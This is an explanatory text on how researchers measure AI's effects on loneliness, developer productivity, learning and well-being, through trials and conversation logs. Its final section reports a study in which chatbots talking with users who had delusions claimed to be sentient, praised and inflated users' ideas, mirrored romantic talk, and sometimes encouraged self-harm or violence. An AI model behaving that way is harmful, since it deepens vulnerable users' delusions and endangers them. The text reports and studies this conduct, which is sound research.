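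More people dropped out of the control group than the group that abstained for two weeks, although the design was meant to guard against the opposite. Payment may explain this, since the two-week group earned an $80 bonus, while the control group earned $5.71 for abstaining for a day and then had to keep filling in surveys for much the same fee. The experiment would understate the benefit of stopping if the loneliest members of the control group left, because the remaining ones would look less lonely, and overstate it if the happiest left. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method that keeps the answers people gave before leaving, but it assumes that the recorded data can account for who left.

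Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference would be 1 point, half of what the university in the earlier example considers important. This group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. Their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly, and their working time changed little.

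Zhao and colleagues preregistered a comparison of loneliness at the end of the two weeks, adjusted for loneliness at the start. Their main analysis instead used all five surveys to estimate the average difference over the whole period, and also adjusted for age and other characteristics. There are good reasons for the change, since it uses more data and includes people who left halfway. But it weakens preregistration's protection against chance results, and the p-value of 0.028 is only modestly below the 5% threshold.

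Zhao and colleagues disclosed the change in method and also ran an analysis close to the original plan, weighted to allow for dropout. Its estimates were similar in size and in the same direction, so the new method is unlikely to have created the effect, though a similar estimate could still fall short of statistical significance. They designed the experiment to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found, so the result needs a larger replication.

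Participants' accounts suggest how ordinary use might affect loneliness. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they could not ask ChatGPT. In their written answers at the end, 7.7% of the group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. The researchers' statistical analysis also linked the fall in loneliness to spending more time with others and being more satisfied with that time. However, they label this analysis exploratory, and participants were not randomly assigned to become more sociable.

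Two weeks after the experiment, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had abstained for two weeks were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 SD. This figure is higher than the earlier one, but it comes from fewer people and a different analysis, so it is not good evidence that the benefit grew. They also said they were using AI less than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the difference in use between the groups was not statistically significant. Some people may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or the smaller sample may have been too small to detect a real change.

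OpenAI funded participants' compensation through its mental health grants. Zhao and colleagues state that they had already decided to study ChatGPT and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. They suggest that developers design assistants that encourage people to work with each other. They do not recommend giving up AI, because it can also be useful.

### Comparing the designs

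| | Li and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance decided | Whether students texted a chatbot, texted a student or kept a diary | How people communicated with ChatGPT and what they discussed | Whether regular users gave up AI for two weeks or one day |
| Length | Two weeks | Four weeks | Two weeks, with a survey two weeks later |
| Result for loneliness | No advantage of the chatbot over a diary, and a benefit from texting a student | No significant difference between conditions | Slightly less loneliness after two weeks without AI |
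| A question it leaves open | Does a chatbot help people who are severely isolated? | Are people better off with ChatGPT or without it? | What happens to people who use AI for company or refuse to stop? |

The UBC trial and the deactivation experiment both suggest that contact with other people matters more than what a chatbot provides. Students became less lonely when they had another student to text, and ChatGPT users saw more people when they could not use AI. The French trial fits this pattern, because people who talked to AI every day spent less time with friends and family. These results support the youth worker's worry that a chatbot can replace human company, although the only direct evidence that AI use reduces contact comes from adults, not first-year students.

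The UBC trial and the deactivation experiment tested different things, which may explain why only the second suggests that chatbots do harm. The UBC students talked to a new chatbot for two weeks on top of whatever else they did, while Zhao and colleagues took away assistants that people had already built into their work and home lives. People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, perhaps because the effect takes time to develop, though long-standing users may also differ in other ways. The UBC trial also had only about 100 students in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD in either direction.

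The results on heavy use are harder to reconcile. If long daily sessions had made people lonely in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest users should benefit most from giving up AI. But in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the time people spent on AI each day did not predict how much their loneliness changed. This makes it somewhat more likely that loneliness led, at least in part, to heavy use than that heavy use led to loneliness. The evidence is weak because participants estimated their own daily use and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. People who use a chatbot as a romantic partner might respond quite differently.

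None of the three trials tested a companion chatbot for a full term against a university's usual services. A university could do this by randomly offering first-year students the chatbot, a fellow student to text, or neither, and surveying all of them for twelve weeks. It could then ask a random half of the students still using the chatbot to stop for two weeks, while leaving them free to return to it. If those students became less lonely than the ones who kept using it, the university would have evidence that stopping reduces loneliness, which the first twelve weeks could not provide.

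## Running field experiments at work and in schools

Employers and schools already decide who gets which software, when work is due and how to examine pupils. If they cooperate, researchers can randomise one of these decisions and use the ordinary deadline or exam to measure the result. In such a field experiment, participants mostly do what they would have done anyway. But they also share tools, choose their own tasks and avoid conditions they dislike, any of which can distort the result.

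### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise single tasks, people, whole classes or teams, or whole workplaces. Randomising tasks gives the most information per participant. If a programmer does ten tasks with AI and ten without, researchers can compare the programmer's own times, so it matters less that some programmers are four times as fast as others. But one task can affect the next. A programmer who uses an assistant to understand an unfamiliar part of the code will also be faster on the next task done without it, so the comparison will understate the benefit. This design also cannot show whether people lose skills over time, because everyone uses AI for about half their tasks.

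Effects can even carry over within one conversation. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, in which an AI assistant helped customer service staff identify a customer's problem and propose a solution. Staff with the assistant replied faster and contributed more to the conversation, even in later stages where they no longer had it. Researchers who randomised the stages of a chat would have treated those later stages as work without AI and missed part of the effect. The assistant hardly changed how likely customers were to rate the chat, which makes the ratings easier to compare. If it had prompted annoyed customers to leave without rating, satisfaction would have seemed to rise.

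Randomising people rather than tasks prevents a person's work with AI from affecting their work without it. However, colleagues help each other, and a pupil with a chatbot can send its answers to a friend without one. Randomising whole classes or teams keeps most of this sharing within one group. But classmates have the same teacher and timetable, so randomising 1,000 pupils in 50 whole classes provides less information than randomising 1,000 pupils individually.

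The unit of randomisation also depends on whose use of AI is being studied. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes an experiment in a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025 that randomised 193 teachers, who taught more than 2,800 pupils. The draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, examines how teachers' use of AI affects their pupils, which an experiment that gave the pupils a chatbot could not have tested. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, suspects that teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own.

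Some effects only appear across a whole company. If half of a company's programmers get an AI assistant, comparing them with the other half will not show whether the assistant leads the company to hire fewer programmers. To measure that, researchers would have to randomise whole companies, and few companies would let a researcher decide whether they can buy a tool.

### Comparing early and late adopters

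When researchers cannot permanently withhold a tool from anyone, they can study a staggered roll-out, in which groups get it at different times, ideally in random order. A school with 30 classes could draw lots for the 15 that get a tutoring program in September and give it to the rest in January. The waiting classes are the control group until then, so the comparison lasts only one term.

More often, managers choose which teams get the tool first. Researchers can then compare how much each team's results changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one team gets an assistant in March and goes from finishing 100 tasks a month to 120, while a team still waiting for it goes from 80 to 90 over the same period. The early team improved by 20 tasks and the waiting team by 10, so the estimated effect is 10 tasks a month. This is correct only if the early team would also have improved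 by 10 tasks without the assistant. If managers gave it first to the team that was already improving fastest, the estimate is too high. Researchers should check whether the two teams were following similar trends before March, although this does not guarantee that the trends would have stayed similar afterwards.

Microsoft gave particular divisions and individuals access to the coding tool Claude Code first, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Those engineers may have been more enthusiastic than others or had work better suited to the tool. Microsoft's engineers had also used other AI coding tools for years, so comparing them before and after the roll-out cannot measure the effect of AI as a whole.

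*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used difference-in-differences on data from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, their programmers added 30% more lines of code. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the new code and sent more of it back for changes, which an experiment that counted only lines of code would have missed. The companies chose when to adopt, so the estimates hold only if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way.

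In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 firms that already stored their code on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform, when it launched the AI assistant GitHub Copilot for companies in January 2023. Large firms have to involve lawyers, security staff and buyers before they adopt new software, so it was easier to add Copilot during a regular review of their GitHub contract. The firms had set the dates of these reviews before Copilot existed, so they had not chosen them with AI in mind.

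A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting to be reviewed, and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower. The 7.6% figure averages over all reviewed firms, including the many whose decision about Copilot did not depend on the review. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring fell by 29% among firms that adopted Copilot earlier because of the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, but the firms did not lay off more people.

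Simpler comparisons would have given the wrong answer. Early adopters were already hiring more people before Copilot's launch, so comparing them with other firms could have made Copilot appear to create jobs. Comparing hiring before and after the launch would have made a general downturn look like an effect of Copilot, because the monthly hiring rate also fell from 2.7% to 1.8% at firms that never adopted it.

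The method assumes that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. Two checks support this assumption. Review dates did not affect technical hiring before the launch, or the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff after it. The study is not fully independent, because Dillon works at Microsoft's research division and the adoption data come from GitHub. It also covers only established firms, and people they did not hire may have found work elsewhere.

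### METR's first experiment with developers

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, randomised individual tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large public software projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. The programmers received $150 an hour and listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

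Developers first estimated how long each of their tasks would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

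The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before the experiment, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

Average times differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by how long developers had expected them to take without AI. Adjusting for those estimates reduced the difference to 19%.

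Fixing the list of tasks before random assignment also prevented AI use from changing what counted as a task. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per expected hour of work when they could use AI, so measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain. But developers who use AI may write longer code that does the same job, or split one job into several smaller ones.

The screen recordings showed that the developers mostly followed the rules. They used AI in 83.6% of the tasks where it was allowed, and Becker and colleagues found three cases of forbidden use in 54 recordings. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their large, old projects very well,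 so an assistant had less to add.

These explanations are tentative because the researchers did not randomise how well developers knew their project or how reliable the AI was. The confidence interval also includes a slowdown of only 2%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. The evidence against relying on self-reports is stronger, because the developers misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower.

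One participant later described another weakness of the experiment in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. He had held back some important or daunting tasks because he did not want to risk having to do them without AI. If other developers did the same, the experiment left out some of the tasks where AI helped most. This became a serious problem in the next experiment.

### Developers who would not work without AI

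In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools. It collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first experiment, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
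| From August 2025 | 10 from the first experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later point estimates are speed-ups, but both intervals include zero. More importantly, METR judged the estimates unreliable because developers were avoiding work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably put off more people. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

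To see how much this can matter, suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 50% of the time on the 40 that suit it and 5% on the other 60.

| | Tasks that suit AI | Other tasks | Hours saved with AI | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All their work | 40 | 60 | 20 + 3 = 23 out of 100 | 23% |
| Half the tasks that suit AI withheld | 20 | 60 | 10 + 3 = 13 out of 80 | About 16% |
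| All the tasks that suit AI withheld | 0 | 60 | 3 out of 60 | 5% |

The coin flip works perfectly in every row, but it gives a fair estimate only for the tasks developers submit, not for all their work. Collecting ten times as many tasks the same way would only make the estimate of the 16% more precise.

Developers who refuse to take part add to the error. Suppose the numbers above describe four-fifths of all developers, and the remaining fifth would save 50% of their time on every task but decline to join. The true average saving is then about 28%, but the experiment's estimate is still 16%.

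Tasks can also drop out of the data after they are randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour without AI and half take five, and AI halves the time each task takes. The average should be 3 hours without AI and 1.5 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks they have to do without AI, the average without AI falls to about 2.3 hours, and the saving appears to be 36% instead of 50%. Adjusting for the expected length of each task, as METR does, can correct for much of this bias, but only if developers predict the length well.

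Other problems could make the estimate too high or too low. Developers may do something else while an agent works, which makes it unclear how much time to count for the task. Some developers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. If they skip documentation when they work without AI, for example, they finish sooner but produce less.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the public data to explore how large the bias might be. The speed-up was 6% across all tasks, 12% for tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% for the rest. The larger gain on tasks where developers expected the most help supports METR's concern. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown large gains, TFD estimated a speed-up of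 about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up and does not offer the figure as a best guess. The missing tasks could have shown much larger gains than any in the data.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the experiment provided only very weak evidence of how much. The true effect is likely to be larger than the estimates, but they are not a firm lower limit because of the uncertainty about time and quality.

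### Other ways to measure the gain

METR listed six alternatives:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more developers to accept working without AI.
- Records of real work, such as saved conversations with coding agents, do not require anyone to give up AI, but users choose when to use it.
- Questionnaires are cheap, but people find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI.
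- Giving every participant the same fixed task prevents them from choosing tasks that suit or avoid AI, at some cost in realism.
- Tests of agents working alone show what the tools can do, but not how much they help a person.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing reduces the problem of withheld tasks. It makes refusals more likely, and it needs more participants.

METR has since tried several of these methods. In February 2026, it used 5,305 conversations between its own staff and Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time saved, according to METR's *Notes*. In May it published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and doctoral students, about how AI had changed the speed of their work and the value of what they produced.

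The median respondent said AI tripled their speed. On the three questions about value, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much as without AI. Someone might use AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten, but they would not have bothered to make it without AI. They are ten times as fast at that task, but the chart adds little to the value of their work. A related note from METR, *Task Substitution and Uplift*, therefore separates gains on the tasks people did before AI, gains on the tasks they do now, and gains in value.

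The survey is weak evidence about the true gain. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first experiment had judged their speed. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more in at least two of their answers. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change in value. Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether their answers change over time but would not test their accuracy.

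METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that further trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

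Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers avoided the earlier experiment. But the 1.8 measures the advantage of one model over another, not the total gain from AI. Researchers could follow progress by repeating such comparisons with each new model, but they would need many kinds of task, because a model may be unusually good at making this sort of program faster.

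AI companies also hold data that could help, but researchers who use it may need the company's consent to publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used non-public information from Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of this assessment on trust, whereas they can check the developer experiments against the published data.

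### Practising with AI, then taking an exam without it

Employers mainly want finished work, but schools set exercises so that pupils learn from doing them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how well pupils worked with AI and then without it, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils from the ninth to the eleventh grade, in about fifty classrooms, and ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat program similar to ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only their textbooks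 and notes. Afterwards, all the pupils took an exam on the same material without AI.

The figures in the table come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, and each compares pupils who had AI with the control group.

| Program | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

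Practice scores with AI measure what the pupil and the program can do together, so the practice results alone made both programs look very effective. A pupil who copies an answer gets the same credit as one who understands it. All the pupils had the same tools in the exam, so the difference between the groups shows how the practice had changed what they could do themselves. In the abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch".

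Even if pupils have AI for the rest of their lives, they will need some knowledge of mathematics to notice when an answer is wrong, and later topics build on earlier ones. Some people object that an exam without AI tests a skill pupils may not need, which is a reasonable objection for some skills. A future trial could give every group two exams, one with AI and one without. The exam with AI would show whether practising with it makes pupils better at using it.

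The Turkish study tested a 2023 model in one school over a few sessions. Newer models may explain mathematics better, but they are also better at doing a pupil's homework, so nobody can tell from their higher benchmark scores whether the harm has grown or shrunk.

### Trials in 2026

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. For each time slot, they randomly chose which of two computer rooms would allow AI. Students in that room could use any AI tool, including a ready-to-use ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, while those in the other room could use only traditional sources. Without AI, all the students then took a test, and a week later they took another and wrote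 a second essay.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test than those who had not, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Their second essays were also 0.24 SD better. Both groups spent about the same time learning, but students with AI spent more of it reading and searching and less of it writing.

Several differences from the Turkish trial could explain the opposite result. Pupils learn mathematics by solving problems, so a program that solves the problems for them removes the practice, whereas students can learn a good deal about gene editing by asking for an explanation. The undergraduates also knew that their performance would affect their pay. The fixed time limit gave them little reason to let AI finish the work early, while students working at home can use the time they save for something else.

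The way students used AI also seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept their advantage a week later, while the advantage faded for those who had AI write for them. This evidence is much weaker than the comparison between rooms because students chose how to use AI, and only about 9% of AI users, probably about seven people, mainly had it do the work. To test whether the type of use matters, researchers could randomly assign some students a chatbot that explains but refuses to write.

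*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a much larger trial, with 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their students. Students learned more, as measured by supervised, in-person exams taken without AI. The size of the trial and the choice of exam make this stronger evidence than a rise in homework marks. Because instructors designed different tools, the average result supports letting them do so, but it does not show that any particular tool works or that a school could buy one and get the same benefit.

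In schools, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes practitioner-led randomised trials of Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The tutor gives feedback on written answers to exam questions, while pupils in the control group revise on their own as usual. This comparison can help a school decide whether to add the tutor to ordinary revision. The trials are meant to be quick enough to inform schools while the product is still changing. They also examine whether the effect differs for disadvantaged pupils, since an average gain could hide a widening gap between them and other pupils.

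Other school trials test what AI adds to a good alternative. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 trial by Kreijkes and colleagues that compared AI with note-taking in reading exercises at secondary schools. They also cite a trial by Chung and colleagues in a high school programming course. It compared an AI tutor that adapted the order and difficulty of exercises with the same tutor using a fixed order.

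*StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutors with a strong alternative, human tutors, and with no tutoring for the GRE, an admission test for postgraduate study. It concludes that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The researchers counted gains as equivalent if they could rule out a difference of more than 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, so one kind of tutor could still be somewhat better than the other. They added new AI tutors as these became available, which helps keep the evidence current. When comparing an older tutor with a newer one, researchers should use students who took part in the same period, because those who joined later may have differed.

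Tests without AI are also useful at work, where an assistant may make staff faster now but less able to check its output. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who had learned a new programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without AI. In another experiment, by Autor and colleagues, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. A company that randomises access to an assistant could add a short unaided task every few months to see whether its junior staff are acquiring the skills they need to replace the senior ones.

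## Studying records of real use

Researchers use records of what people did on their own to study behaviour and harms that are hard to study in experiments. They can't randomly assign people to fall in love with a chatbot or to confide in one for two years, and some harms are so rare that a trial with a thousand participants might not include a single case. The records can show what users discuss with a model, how their use changes and who uses it most, but they are weaker evidence about causes than experiments are.

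### Who is missing from each source

| Source | What it contains | Who or what is missing | Common privacy protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated conversations | Whole conversations, often linked to a survey | People who refuse, and conversations that donors hold back | Consent, removal of names, paraphrased quotations |
| Browser tools | Conversations collected during ordinary use | People who use only a phone app or won't install the tool | Delay before upload, option to delete |
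| Developers' logs | Use of one company's product by nearly all its users | Use of other products, and users' lives away from the screen | Automatic analysis that keeps only labels |
| Repeated surveys | The same people's feelings and habits over months | People who drop out, and what they said to the chatbot | Code numbers instead of names |
| Public statistics | Totals for a population or a health service | People who don't answer surveys or seek treatment | Publication of totals only |

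Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, since a user may describe a rare illness or a quarrel that colleagues would recognise. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension that collects people's conversations with open models for a public dataset. The extension delays uploads, leaves out technical details such as the internet address, and makes questions about age, location and gender optional. Its consent text still warns users that the content may identify them. Removing the extension stops further sharing but does not delete earlier conversations, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

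### What Character.AI users donated

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined a survey with donated conversations. They used Prolific to recruit American adults who had been on Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible and 1,131 completed the survey, for which they received $4 each.

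Participants could donate conversations for another $20, and 237 of them donated a total of 4,664 conversations containing 464,687 messages. (Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports 244 donors.) Donors had to install a browser extension and download files, which probably put off people who are less comfortable with computers. They also chose which conversations to share, so they could leave out the most embarrassing ones.

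The researchers measured companionship in three ways. When participants had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% picked companionship. When they described their relationship with their chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner", according to GPT-4o's classification of their answers. A model running on the researchers' own computers summarised each donated conversation, and GPT-4o classified the summaries. By this measure, 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that involved companionship.

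The last figure is high partly because donors shared about 20 conversations each, and one qualifying conversation was enough to count a donor. Many conversations were also role-play. Romantic scenes appeared in 68.0% of them, and someone who writes a love story with an invented character for fun may not think of it as company. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between role-play and companionship, which is a good reason to use several measures.

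Participants also answered six questions about their satisfaction with life, mood, loneliness, support and sense of belonging. Those who picked companionship as their main use scored on average 0.48 points lower than people who used chatbots just as intensively for other reasons (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). That is roughly a third of a standard deviation. The gap was 0.32 points when the researchers used people's own descriptions instead. Donors with a larger share of companionship conversations also scored lower, after a statistical correction for who had chosen to donate.

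More intensive use in general went with higher well-being, but this is limited evidence against fears about heavy use because only two of the seven questions on intensity were about the amount of use. The other five were about emotional connection to chatbots and their place in daily life, so people who tend to give positive answers may have scored high on both intensity and well-being. Among donors, the researchers found no clear link between the two.

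The companionship gap was wider among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more about themselves, but only when the researchers defined companionship by people's main reason for use. When they used people's own descriptions instead, neither pattern was statistically significant, so the finding about disclosure is less certain than Stanford HAI's article suggests. The article also reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but the researchers surveyed each person only once and could not observe anyone getting worse.

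People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and may have been unhappier before they started. In an analysis that adjusted for the number of close contacts but not for intensity, the gap shrank to 0.22 points, and the confidence interval almost reached zero. The link between companionship use and lower well-being appears with every measure, but its size depends on what the researchers adjust for.

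### How OpenAI analysed millions of conversations

OpenAI can study ChatGPT use without relying on people to donate their conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which had contributors from MIT, analysed more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use. It focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT in Advanced Voice Mode, and compared heavy users of that mode with a random sample of its users. Heavy users were those who ranked among the mode's 1,000 most active users on any day of the study.

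The researchers used 25 classifiers, each a written question that a language model answered about a conversation. One question was whether the assistant had used a pet name such as "honey". Five broad classifiers ran first and covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The 20 narrower ones ran only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation. This saved a great deal of computing, but the narrower classifiers were never run on any emotional conversation that the broad ones missed.

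Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who mainly spoke English rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth of users for each classifier regularly showed signs of emotional use, and a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. A study of 237 donors would include few such people, and an average over all users would hide them.

The logs contained little about the users, not even their gender. To find out how they felt, OpenAI showed some of them a short survey and received 4,076 responses. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, but only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English for this comparison. The survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, where voice mode was first available.

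Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Most changed little, but small groups showed more or fewer emotional signs as the weeks passed. They could not tell whether the model or something in the users' lives caused these changes, which is one reason OpenAI and MIT also ran their randomised trial.

To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations in the main analysis, and the researchers kept only the labels, linked to internal account identifiers. This is much safer than storing the text for the study, but a label such as "potentially dependent" is still sensitive when attached to an account.

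OpenAI published the classifiers' instructions, so outsiders can try them on other conversations. But they can't rerun the analysis on the same ChatGPT conversations, check whether the labels are accurate, or test whether a different definition of heavy users would change the result. Even if European law eventually gives approved researchers access to such data, OpenAI may no longer have conversations from 2024.

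### How researchers check a classifier

Researchers usually check a classifier by having several people label a random sample without seeing its answers, then comparing the two sets of labels. Zhang and colleagues had three people review 50 of the relationship descriptions, and GPT-4o agreed with them 92% of the time on average. Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of OpenAI's own examples. The link with the survey answers is some further evidence that the classifiers work, but it can't show how many conversations they got wrong.

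A high rate of agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of conversations show emotional dependence, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore need to know how many real cases a classifier detects and how often it raises a false alarm.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 conversations show dependence. A classifier that detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 90 real cases and 198 false ones. The published rate would be 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the total:

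true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected rate is (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1%. The correction works only if the classifier's error rates are the same in the new data as in the sample that people checked. A classifier tested on typed English may make more mistakes on transcripts of speech or on jokes between friends.

Long conversations can also be overcounted. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and a single flag is enough to count the whole conversation, a harmless conversation with 100 messages has a 63% chance of being counted. Heavy users, who tend to have long conversations, would then look more emotional than they are. For the ChatGPT logs, Phang and colleagues avoided this particular error by having the model classify each conversation as a whole.

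### Conversations with users who had delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose conversations with chatbots showed signs of delusions, which clinicians define as fixed beliefs that people keep despite evidence against them. One of them took their own life. The researchers found participants through a survey, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The non-profit obtained consent and removed identifying details before passing on conversations. The researchers have not published the full logs.

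The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A team that included a psychiatrist read samples and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to each message, with the three previous messages as context.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its own, and attributed great importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot restated a user's idea, praised it and then said it had grand implications. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within its next few messages.

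Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either the user or the model, as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, but people who already intended to talk for a long time may also have been more likely to turn romantic.

The researchers compared Gemini's labels with human ones for 560 messages. Gemini matched the human majority 77.9% of the time, though about half of its labels would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority. A similar measure gave 0.61 among the human raters. Agreement varied widely between codes. It was 0.08 for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, so the figures for that code mean very little.

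Two researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This check removed false alarms but could not find messages Gemini had missed, so the true numbers could be higher.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9% (about seven cases). After users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper reports two different rates for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3% in a figure and 17% in the text, so neither is safe to quote alone.

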